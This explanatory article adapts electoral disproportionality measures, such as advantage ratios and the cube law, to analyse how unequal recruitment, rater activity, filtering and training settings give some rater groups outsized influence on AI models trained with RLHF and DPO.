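# Measuring disproportionate group influence in AI preference training

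## From rater judgments to a trained model, and from votes to seats

In preference training, people called raters compare an AI language model's answers, and a training procedure shifts the model toward the answers they prefer. The raters whose judgments enter one training dataset form its rater pool. A pool can be as small as a few dozen people, and developers usually find them through contract-work platforms and data companies. A group that is common in the pool, or whose members do most of the comparing, can therefore influence the model out of proportion to its share of the population.

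Political scientists have long studied the same kind of gap between parties' shares of the vote and their shares of the seats, which rarely match. In the United Kingdom's 2024 general election, Reform UK won 14% of the votes and 1% of the seats, as the BBC reported in *Biggest-ever gap between number of votes and MPs hits Reform and Greens*. Scholars of elections call this mismatch disproportionality and have several indices for it. Those indices can also describe groups of raters if population share replaces vote share and share of influence on training replaces seat share. They then measure how far the groups' influence on the trained model differs from their shares of the population.

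### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is still the dominant form of preference training, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). The largest developers still use human preferences in training. For example, Google (2026) listed human-preference data among the training material in a public data summary for its Gemini models.

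A language model first learns to predict the next words in a large body of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, a step they call supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is the starting point, or reference model, for the training steps that follow.

Next the developer assembles a set of prompts, has the reference model write two or more answers to each, and asks a rater which is better. A comparison is a single judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another. OpenAI described this process in unusual detail for its model InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The raters were about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI and selected with a screening test. They ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four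 answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The ranking data covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons, although two raters who judged the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time.

Many interfaces also let raters record how much better one answer is than the other. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale. But nearly everyone reduces these grades to one chosen and one rejected answer before training, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF. A mild preference then counts as much as a strong one, just as a reluctant vote counts as much as an enthusiastic one.

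The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance of winning, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

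To estimate the rewards, developers train a second neural network, the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure. Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. The network thereby settles on the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If 75 of 100 comparisons favour one answer over another, and the network is free to fit that pair exactly, the difference in reward comes out at log 3, or about 1.1.

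This formula averages all comparisons without identifying who made them, so a group that supplies more comparisons makes up more of the average. Fitting one reward model or language model to everyone's comparisons in this way is called pooled training. It also settles disagreements between raters, though no one has chosen a voting rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call pooled training a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

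In the last stage the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the scores. The reward model is accurate only for answers fairly similar to those that raters saw. For this reason the training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

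KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the ideal trained model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The smaller β is, the more strongly the trained model favours the answer with the higher reward. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the trained model favours the higher-reward answer by 2.7 to 1, or 73%, which is also the probability that a rater prefers that answer under the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0.5 the odds are 7.4 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are about 22,000 to 1.

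Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Turning the solution around expresses the reward through the language model itself: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the trained model's probability for the answer and π_ref the reference model's. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons by minimising the average of

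−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning stage, but it pools the raters' judgments exactly as RLHF does. Comparisons that count equally in the average can still influence the model unequally, because each training step gives more weight to those the current model gets wrong. Comparisons it already predicts change it very little.

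For most commercial models, outsiders cannot see any of the data behind these steps. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. As of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. Many developers also use comparisons made by other AI models, but the proportion is not public.

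### Votes, seats and disproportionality

In *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral Systems*, Gallagher (1991) calls a result perfectly proportional when each party's share of the seats equals its share of the votes. Gallagher's example shows why this almost never happens. In a district with five seats and 100,000 votes, party A wins 60,000 votes, party B 28,000 and party C 12,000. Their proportional shares would be 3, 1.4 and 0.6 seats. Seats can't be divided, so these shares have to be rounded, and the common methods round differently.

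The d'Hondt method awards seats one at a time. It divides each party's votes by one more than the number of seats the party already holds, then gives the next seat to the party with the highest result. Party A gets four seats and C gets none. The largest-remainders method instead sets a quota of 20,000 votes per seat. A gets three seats and B gets one, and the last seat goes to C, whose 12,000 leftover votes exceed B's 8,000. The Sainte-Laguë method, which divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on, gives the same result. A modified version that uses 1.4 instead of 1 as the first divisor gives the last seat to B.

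The table shows each party's seats and, in brackets, its share of the seats divided by its share of the votes.

| Party | Vote share | d'Hondt | Largest remainders, Sainte-Laguë | Modified Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4 (1.33) | 3 (1.00) | 3 (1.00) |
| B | 28% | 1 (0.71) | 1 (0.71) | 2 (1.43) |
| C | 12% | 0 (0) | 1 (1.67) | 0 (0) |

The number in brackets is the advantage ratio. A value of 1 means proportional representation, a value above 1 means over-representation, and a value below 1 means under-representation. Hanretty (2026), in *The measurement of disproportionality in mixed member systems*, points out that the average of the ratios, weighted by vote share, must equal 1 because vote shares and seat shares each add up to 100%. If one party is over-represented, at least one other must therefore be under-represented.

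Gallagher argues that none of these methods is the most proportional by every measure, because each minimises a different one. The d'Hondt method keeps the highest ratio in the table as low as possible, at 1.33, but gives C no seats. Disproportionality indices, which combine all the gaps into one number, also differ in which gaps they weight most heavily.

### Population shares and influence shares

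In preference training, the target population corresponds to the electorate. It consists of the people whose preferences the model is meant to reflect, such as the adults of a country or all of the model's users. A group's population share, p, is its fraction of the target population and corresponds to the vote share. Its influence share, q, is its fraction of the influence on training, by some stated measure, and corresponds to the seat share. The advantage ratio becomes q/p. This ratio is adapted from the electoral measure and is not an established statistic for groups of raters.

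*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a closely related measure. It groups people by the answer they like best, then divides the trained model's probability of giving that answer by the group's population share. The paper's standard of proportional alignment requires this ratio to be at least a set floor for every group, and a floor of 1 means perfect proportionality.

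In an invented example of the adaptation, groups A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the target population. The developer recruits 100 raters, of whom 60 belong to A, 30 to B and 10 to C. Raters in A and C make 10 comparisons each, while those in B make 30 each, perhaps because they work on the task full-time. The dataset therefore has 1,600 comparisons.

| Group | Population share | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Comparisons | Share of comparisons | Advantage ratio by raters | Advantage ratio by comparisons |
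|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60 | 10 | 600 | 37.5% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| B | 30% | 30 | 30 | 900 | 56.25% | 1.00 | 1.875 |
| C | 20% | 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.25% | 0.50 | 0.3125 |

Among the recruited raters, B has exactly its proportional share and A has somewhat more than its share. In the data that the reward model is trained on, B has almost twice its proportional share and A has too little. C has too little in both. Suppose that everyone in B prefers one answer to some prompt, everyone in A and C prefers the other, and the groups supply comparisons on this prompt in the same proportions as overall. Then 56.25% of the comparisons favour an answer that 30% of the population prefers.

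### Where the correspondence is loose

Seats come in whole numbers and are easy to count, whereas influence is continuous and can't be read directly from a finished model. A developer who has kept records can easily count the comparisons each group supplied, but this measures what the group put into training, which may differ from how much it influenced the model. Unlike seats, however, comparisons can be given fractional weights. Five seats can't be divided among A, B and C in shares of exactly 50, 30 and 20%, but a developer can weight the comparisons to give the groups exactly those shares of the data, provided that every group has at least some raters.

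Influence can also be defined in several reasonable ways, which can give completely different results. Kim and colleagues describe two groups of almost equal size, one of which prefers the first of two answers and the other the second. Each group's share of the comparisons matches its share of the population, but RLHF without a penalty produces a model that always gives the slightly larger group's answer. Both groups have an advantage ratio of 1 when influence is measured by comparisons, but when it is measured by the model's answers, the larger group's ratio is nearly 2 and the smaller group's is 0. Inputs can also be counted in different ways. InstructGPT's training formula averaged the comparisons within each ranking, so a list of nine answers supplied six times as many comparisons as a list of four but carried no more weight in the average.

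In both elections and training, the ratio depends on the choice of denominator. Scottish voters cast one vote for a local candidate and one for a party list. In 2026 the Scottish National Party took 44.6% of the seats with 27.2% of the list vote and 38% of the constituency vote, according to Hanretty, so its ratio is 1.64 by the list vote or 1.17 by the constituency vote. In Albania in 2005 the Democratic Party encouraged its supporters to give their list votes to smaller allied parties. It won 40% of the seats with 7.7% of the list vote and 44% of the constituency vote, so it was either hugely over-represented or slightly under-represented, depending on which vote is used. Similarly, a developer who switches the target population from a country's adults to the model's users changes every p without changing the training data.

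Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast the fixed list of candidates in an election with the endless range of possible prompts and answers in preference training. Each rater sees a tiny part of that range, and nothing guarantees that different groups see similar parts. If most of C's comparisons concerned spreadsheet layout, C would have had little influence on politics or religion, however many comparisons it made. A reward model must also score answers that no rater ever saw, so a comparison can affect the model's behaviour on quite different prompts. A simple count of comparisons does not capture this effect.

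Influence shares among raters add up to 100% only because they exclude everyone else who influences training. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions that InstructGPT's raters followed and answered their questions about difficult cases, and OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts. A rater pool could match the population perfectly and still work within limits that other people had set. Whether it should match depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes raters who act as a "mini-legislature" for the wider population from raters who only extend the designers' own judgments to new cases. In the second role, a gap between q and p is not a fault in itself.

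## How rater pools come to differ from the population

Rater pools rarely match the target population, even when a developer tries to match it. Before the developer fits a model, some groups sign up in larger numbers than others, some raters do far more of the work, quality checks remove people unevenly, and different groups judge different prompts.

Elections have similar problems. In *An Integrated Perspective on the Three Potential Sources of Partisan Bias*, Grofman, Koetzle and Brunell (1997) study systems in which one party needs a smaller share of the vote than its rival to win the same share of seats. They trace this partisan bias to malapportionment, turnout differences and the geographic distribution of votes. Their examples use two parties and single-seat districts.

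- Malapportionment means that districts have unequal populations. R wins three districts by 80,000 votes to 70,000, while D wins two districts, each twice as populous, by 160,000 to 140,000. R has 60% of the seats with 520,000 votes, although D has 530,000.
- Turnout can differ between districts of equal population. D wins four districts by 60,000 to 30,000, and R wins three by 80,000 to 40,000. Each party has 360,000 votes, but D has four seats and R has three.
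- Geography matters even when populations and turnout are equal. D wins two districts by 100,000 to 50,000 and loses three by 70,000 to 80,000. It has 54.7% of the votes and 40% of the seats, because it piles up votes in districts it would have won anyway.

Recruitment in a rater pool corresponds to malapportionment in elections, the number of comparisons per rater to turnout, and the spread of a group's comparisons across prompts to geography. This is an adaptation of the electoral scheme, and the match is closest for recruitment and loosest for prompts. Rejected work is not a separate category because it only reduces the number of raters or comparisons a group has left.

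Unequal districts and unequal turnout do not produce partisan bias by themselves. Every US state has two senators whatever its population, yet Grofman and colleagues found no significant malapportionment bias in the Senate elections of 1984, 1986 and 1988, because neither party's support was strongly linked to a state's size. Similarly, a pool with too many young raters changes the trained model only if young people prefer different answers from older people. The advantage ratio shows the excess of young raters whether or not their preferences differ.

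Groups clearly differ on some tasks. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of nearly identical online comments about different social groups and asked whether a moderator should treat the two alike. Answers varied with age, political stance and education, but not measurably with gender. The odds of accepting different treatment were 21% lower for people who had finished only high school than for those with a bachelor's degree. Having too many graduates in a pool would therefore skew a model trained on this question, but having too many men probably would not.

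*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports smaller differences in an experiment with InstructGPT's raters. OpenAI split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. But all the raters came through the same two suppliers and passed the same screening, so the result is weak evidence about people outside the pool.

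### Recruitment

In the three-group example, recruitment turns population shares of 50, 30 and 20% into rater shares of 60, 30 and 10%. Group C is like an electoral district with too few seats for its population. The comparison works well here because raters, like seats, come in whole numbers, and a developer can decide how many each group gets.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) points out that rater pools are typically convenience samples, consisting of whoever is easy to hire. Who ends up in the pool depends heavily on the supplier. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey for OpenAI's early work on summaries were more likely to be White and American. Two years later, 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters answered a similar survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22%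 Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. With only 19 respondents, one person changes each figure by about five percentage points.

OpenAI stated that it could not legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria. Instead, it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and considered their answers.

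*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic recruited raters mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic tried international workers but found in spot checks that their data was considerably lower in quality, so it then invited only workers based in the United States. It did not study the difference in quality systematically.

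For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought a broad range of participants. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they drew samples of 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of places and balanced men and women where possible.

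Each participant first completed a survey on their background and values, then had about six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two had to be about the participant's values, and two had to be about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and every rating links to a profile of the person who gave it.

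The pool still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. The two census-matched samples, from the United Kingdom and the United States, alone make up 40% of the participants, while those countries have about 5% of the world's population. If the target population were the whole world, their advantage ratio by raters would be about 8.

Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test directly how much recruitment matters. They repeatedly drew small panels from the US sample, picked the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole US sample less well than those chosen by representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 White participants chose models that suited the whole sample slightly better but suited non-White participants worse. The panels only chose among finished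 models, so the test does not show how large these effects would be after training.

Community Alignment, a Meta dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), had 3,603 raters in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. The researchers gave a commercial supplier targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, based where possible on the users of generative AI in each country. The supplier could usually invite the right mix of people, but the mix who did the work was different. In India 69% of the raters were men, against a target of 50%, which gives men an advantage ratio of 1.38 and women one of 0.60. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

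In a second round of recruitment, the team sought out groups that the first had missed. They then used an algorithm to select a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, setting aside 39% of the pool. The subset was still unbalanced by education. In France, half of all raters had at least some graduate education, as did 48% of the balanced subset. Everyone had to read instructions and write explanations in English, which probably kept out many people with less schooling.

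### How much each rater does

Unequal activity takes the three-group example from 60, 30 and 10% of the raters to 37.5, 56.25 and 6.25% of the comparisons. A group's advantage ratio by comparisons is the product of two factors:

(share of raters / population share) × (group's comparisons per rater / pool's average comparisons per rater)

The pool's average is 1,600 / 100 = 16 comparisons.

| Group | Recruitment factor | Activity factor | Advantage ratio by comparisons |
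|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 10/16 = 0.625 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.00 | 30/16 = 1.875 | 1.875 |
| C | 0.50 | 10/16 = 0.625 | 0.3125 |

For A the two factors pull in opposite directions, and activity outweighs recruitment. For C they compound.

Low turnout in district elections benefits different people than low participation in pooled preference training. A district keeps its seat however few people vote there, so low turnout makes each vote worth more. Grofman and colleagues estimate that this gave Democrats an advantage of 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points in the House elections of 1984, 1986 and 1988, because they tended to win districts where fewer people voted. Pooled training reserves no share of influence for each group, so groups whose members submit more ratings have more influence. It is more like a nationwide proportional election in which some voters can cast hundreds of ballots.

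In some rater pools, a few people have produced much of the data. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. Its training data came from 56 contractors, and the busiest five supplied about half of it. Those five were 9% of the pool, so they had more than five times their proportional share. In Anthropic's early data, about 20 people accounted for about 80%. The researchers then judged these prolific workers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations and kept working with the ones they liked, so early activity helped determine who stayed in the pool.

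How a platform pays its workers also makes a difference. Anthropic could easily pay its Upwork contractors by the hour, while its Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount per task and worked much faster. They produced about 80% of the data.

A related Anthropic project paid 324 people in the United States to provoke harmful answers from its models. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so it could not examine whether workers' demographics affected the kinds of attacks they made or how well the attacks worked.

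Limiting how much each rater does prevents most of this imbalance. Lerner and colleagues gave every rater exactly 20 pairs to judge, after noticing that an earlier dataset had let people label as many as they liked. PRISM's target of six conversations had a similar effect. In Community Alignment, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, but raters averaged about 65 comparisons each. Anthropic's published dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, by Zhang and colleagues' count, an average of almost 1,500 each. Developers can also correct for unequal activity afterwards, as Sana and colleagues do by training models on representative panels drawn from PRISM.

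### Whose work is rejected

Developers reject raters for disagreeing with them as well as for carelessness. When choosing raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI compared how candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive text with how its researchers had, and set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. This was demanding, since even the raters it hired agreed with one another slightly less often than that. A candidate with unusual but sincere preferences could easily have failed.

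Coyne argues that removing raters who disagree with the designers makes sense if the raters' role is only to extend the designers' judgments, which is how OpenAI's researchers described that role in InstructGPT. If raters are supposed to reflect a community's standards, the same filter works against that goal by excluding people whose standards differ from the designers'.

Anthropic selected raters for sophisticated writing rather than for agreement with its researchers. It later found that its raters agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, so a typical rater might have missed OpenAI's cutoff for agreement, although the two companies used different tests. Selecting for writing avoids penalising dissent directly, but it probably favours educated, fluent people.

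Meta's team removed more than 350 raters from Community Alignment for failing several checks. Some had failed attention tests, in which only one of the answers was relevant to the prompt. Others had written poor explanations of their choices or appeared to have used AI to write them. Since the explanations had to be in English, this check may have been harder for some groups than others.

Even a modest filter can matter to a small group. If quality checks removed five of C's ten raters and nobody else, C would supply 50 of 1,550 comparisons. Its share would fall from 6.25% to 3.2%, and its advantage ratio from 0.31 to 0.16.

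Developers discard individual judgments too. Anthropic left out every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest strength of preference, and OpenAI dropped ties. A group that tends to choose the middle of the scale loses more of its comparisons this way than a group that tends to choose the ends. Influence shares should therefore include only the comparisons that remain after filtering.

### Which prompts and answers each group sees

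Comparisons on prompts where every group agrees do not change the result, so a group's share of the comparisons on prompts where groups disagree can matter more than its share of the whole dataset.

Suppose 400 of the 1,600 comparisons in the three-group example concern contested topics, with 90 from A, 300 from B and 10 from C. C then supplies 2.5% of these comparisons, an advantage ratio of 0.125, less than half its ratio in the whole dataset. B's ratio rises from 1.875 to 2.5.

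Contested topics can be a small part of the data. Among the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, about 8% asked for opinionated content and 1% for a moral judgment. A few raters could supply most of the ratings on these prompts without supplying an unusually large share of all ratings.

The parallel with geography is limited because a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, while a district's votes decide only that district's seat. Individual prompts also have no clear winner, so a group that loses narrowly still affects the rewards.

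When people choose their own subjects, different groups choose somewhat different ones. Kirk and colleagues divided PRISM's opening messages into 22 topics and calculated an over-representation factor, which is a group's share of the messages on a topic divided by its share of the pool. This is an advantage ratio with the pool in place of the population. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But only 11% of the associations between identity and topic were statistically significant, and 84% of small clusters of similar messages were at least as demographically mixed as expected by chance. This self-selection seems too weak to separate groups completely.

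Developers can also separate raters by how they assign the work. OpenAI's website for its 2020 summary project could give different raters different sets of comparisons. Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness data in separate tasks, so a person who did only one supplied no comparisons for the other. To compare how groups answer the same question, researchers need several people to judge the same prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, while PRISM and Anthropic's dataset have one rater per prompt.

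The answers raters choose between can also limit a group's influence. A rater who wants a religious answer can't express that preference if both answers are secular. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with everyday prompts and 21 models. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases on average. Asking the model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

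The lack of choice also limited the effect of training. The researchers had an AI judge relabel PRISM's comparisons so that the more traditional answer always won, then trained a small Llama model on them with DPO. The judge found the trained model's answers more traditional than the original model's only 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. With the more varied answers, the figure was 81%. In effect, even a group that decided every comparison had little influence, because the answers gave it little to choose between.

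### What developers disclose, and how much human comparisons still matter

To calculate influence shares, an outsider needs to know each rater's group, how many comparisons each rater made, which ones the developer discarded and which prompts they concerned. Anthropic's public dataset contains the comparisons but does not show who made each one. For GPT-4 and OpenAI's subsequent work, *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no further information about how the company hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Researchers who need detailed profiles still use PRISM, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), although PRISM's conversations date from late 2023.

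Companies also use methods other than human comparisons to train their models after the initial stage of text prediction. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons. Coyne describes this as a major new trend, since it costs much less than human feedback and early studies found that it performs about as well or better on benchmarks. In one version, constitutional AI, the judging model applies written principles. Developers also train models without raters on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests.

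Leading models such as Gemini are still trained partly on human preferences, but how much each training method is used in 2026 is not public, and the evidence does not support even a rough estimate.

This limits how well any index for raters can measure a group's influence on a whole model. Suppose people make a quarter of the comparisons in the three-group example and an AI judge makes the rest. B still supplies 56.25% of the human comparisons, but only 14% of the total, and three-quarters of the data comes from none of the groups. But if the developer trained the judge on the same raters' comparisons, B would also influence the model through the judge, and a count of human comparisons would not include that influence.

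Written principles move some of the influence to the people who write them. Coyne argues that designers encode some of their own preferences when they choose specific principles, and that the judging model interprets the words using patterns from its original training text. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, an outside body, which may be a representative sample of the public, chooses the principles. A developer could compare that body's membership with the target population, as with a rater pool, but would need to report the result separately because one principle can affect far more answers than one comparison does.

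## How training enlarges or shrinks a group's share

Group B makes 56.25% of the comparisons in the three-group example, but the trained model can give B's preferred answer more than 90% of the time or less than 10% of the time, even if the same raters make the same number of comparisons. The rate depends on the training settings, the starting model and how consistently each group's raters choose.

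### From a share of the data to a share of the answers

Suppose raters compare only two answers to a prompt, and a fraction f of the comparisons favours answer 1. A reward model that is free to fit this pair exactly sets the difference between the two rewards to log(f/(1 − f)), and training ideally multiplies the starting model's odds by e^(difference/β), where β is the penalty strength. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the odds of answer 1 after training are

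(f/(1 − f))^(1/β)

The model's answers therefore match the data when β is 1. A smaller β enlarges the majority's share, and a larger one moves the answers towards an even split.

In the three-group example, suppose everyone in A and C prefers answer 1 and everyone in B prefers answer 2. The table shows how often the trained model gives B's answer. In the last column, the developer has weighted the comparisons so that each group's share of the data equals its share of the population.

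| β | Power | B's answer, data as collected | B's answer, data reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 53.1% | 39.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 56.25% | 30% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 68.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 92.5% | 0.02% |

At β = 0.1, a model trained on the data as collected gives group B's preferred answer 92.5% of the time. B is 30% of the population, so its advantage ratio is 3.1. Reweighting the data removes B's excess influence but does not make the answers proportional, because Answer 1 then gets about 99.98% of the probability and B's ratio falls to 0.0007. Of the four settings, only β = 1 produces proportional answers from proportional data.

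The formula has the same form as the cube law, a rule of thumb for two-party elections in single-seat districts. Under the cube law, the ratio of the parties' seats is the cube of the ratio of their votes, so a party with 55% of the votes wins about 65% of the seats. The two formulas match when β is 1/3. This comparison is an adaptation, not a published result. Elections exaggerate a lead because of how voters are spread across districts, while training does so because it optimizes for high rewards.

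Real elections follow the cube law only roughly. *Proportionality Profiles of West European Electoral Systems* (Taagepera and Laakso, 1980) plots parties' advantage ratios (seat share divided by vote share) against their vote shares in 15 countries. Under plurality voting, which the United Kingdom used throughout the period, the largest party had a ratio of up to 1.7, while parties with 10 to 20% of the votes had ratios below 0.5. Small regional parties often did better than the law predicts. Similarly, a small group of raters could prevail on prompts where it makes most of the comparisons, such as questions in its own language, even if it lost almost everywhere else.

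### The starting model and preference collapse

A starting model usually gives one answer more often than the other. If it gives B's answer only 20% of the time, training on the data as collected raises this to 24% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 0.1. A strong penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model, and a weak one exaggerates the majority in the data. Neither result is tied to B's 30% share of the population.

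*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model generally matches the reward model's preferences only if β is 1 and the starting model gives all valid answers equal probability. Here β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The result holds even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and other common ways of measuring the distance from the starting model do not remove the mismatch. Stopping training early reduces the mismatch but does not correct the objective that causes it.

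In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the model practically ignores minority preferences. If the penalty is very weak, a narrow majority is enough to cause this. At β = 0.01, for example, a 51 to 49 majority gets its answer 98% of the time. Collapse can also happen if the starting model gives an answer so rarely that no realistic reward can make it common.

Xiao and colleagues found signs of the second problem in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the starting model. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, but the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain this, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so falls quickly as the text gets longer. Many different texts can also express the same view, so a huge gap between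 two texts does not prove that the model almost never expresses one side's opinion.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. It reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model, measured by KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But it matches the model's answers to the preferences in the comparisons rather than those in the population. In the three-group example, the model would give B's answer 56.25% of the time, and all the imbalance from recruitment and unequal activity would remain.

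### Consistency acts like extra votes

So far everyone has always chosen their own group's preferred answer. Real raters do not. Suppose that two groups supply equal numbers of comparisons and prefer opposite answers. Members of the first choose their group's answer 90% of the time, and members of the second choose theirs 60% of the time. The first group's answer wins

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 65%

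of the comparisons, although the groups are the same size. At β = 0.1, it would get 99.8% of the trained model's probability.

In this two-answer case, a group's pull on the result is its share of the comparisons multiplied by (2c − 1), where c is how often its members choose the group's answer. Someone who chooses at random has c = 0.5 and no pull. The first group has a pull of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the second 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the second would need four times as many comparisons as the first to match its pull. Both the example and this calculation are adaptations, not published measures.

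Inconsistent choices by a group's raters can cancel the effect of a large excess of data. Suppose B's raters work quickly and choose B's answer only 75% of the time, while the raters in A and C choose theirs 95% of the time. B still makes 56.25% of the comparisons, but its answer wins only 44.4% of all comparisons. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives B's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with 92.5% when everyone was perfectly consistent.

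Disagreement within a group weakens it in the same way. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, let each type of person have their own rewards and approximate the proportion of comparisons that an answer wins as

σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V

Here m is the average difference in reward between the two answers, V is the variance of that difference across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. σ″ has the opposite sign to m, so variation between people always pulls the result towards 50%.

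For example, if the difference is 1 for everyone, the better answer wins 73.1% of comparisons. If it is 2 for half the people and 0 for the rest, the average is still 1, but the better answer wins only 69.0% (the approximation gives 68.6%). Pooled training leaves out the variance term, so it estimates the difference as 0.80 instead of 1. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving the better answer are about 3,000 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. Shirali and colleagues show that standard methods cannot reliably estimate the variance from anonymous comparisons. Their correction needs a second judgment from each rater.

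A developer who removes inconsistent raters can change which opinion wins. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the ratings that the same person gave to pairs of very similar items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

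In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Such a filter could therefore remove many lenient raters while leaving the pool's mix of ages and genders almost unchanged.

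The study's analysis of similar prompts in PluriHarms used 100 raters and only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered one prompt more harmful in four of those pairs, so some of the gaps between ratings were reasonable. Someone who rates almost everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The raters scored prompts rather than comparing answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

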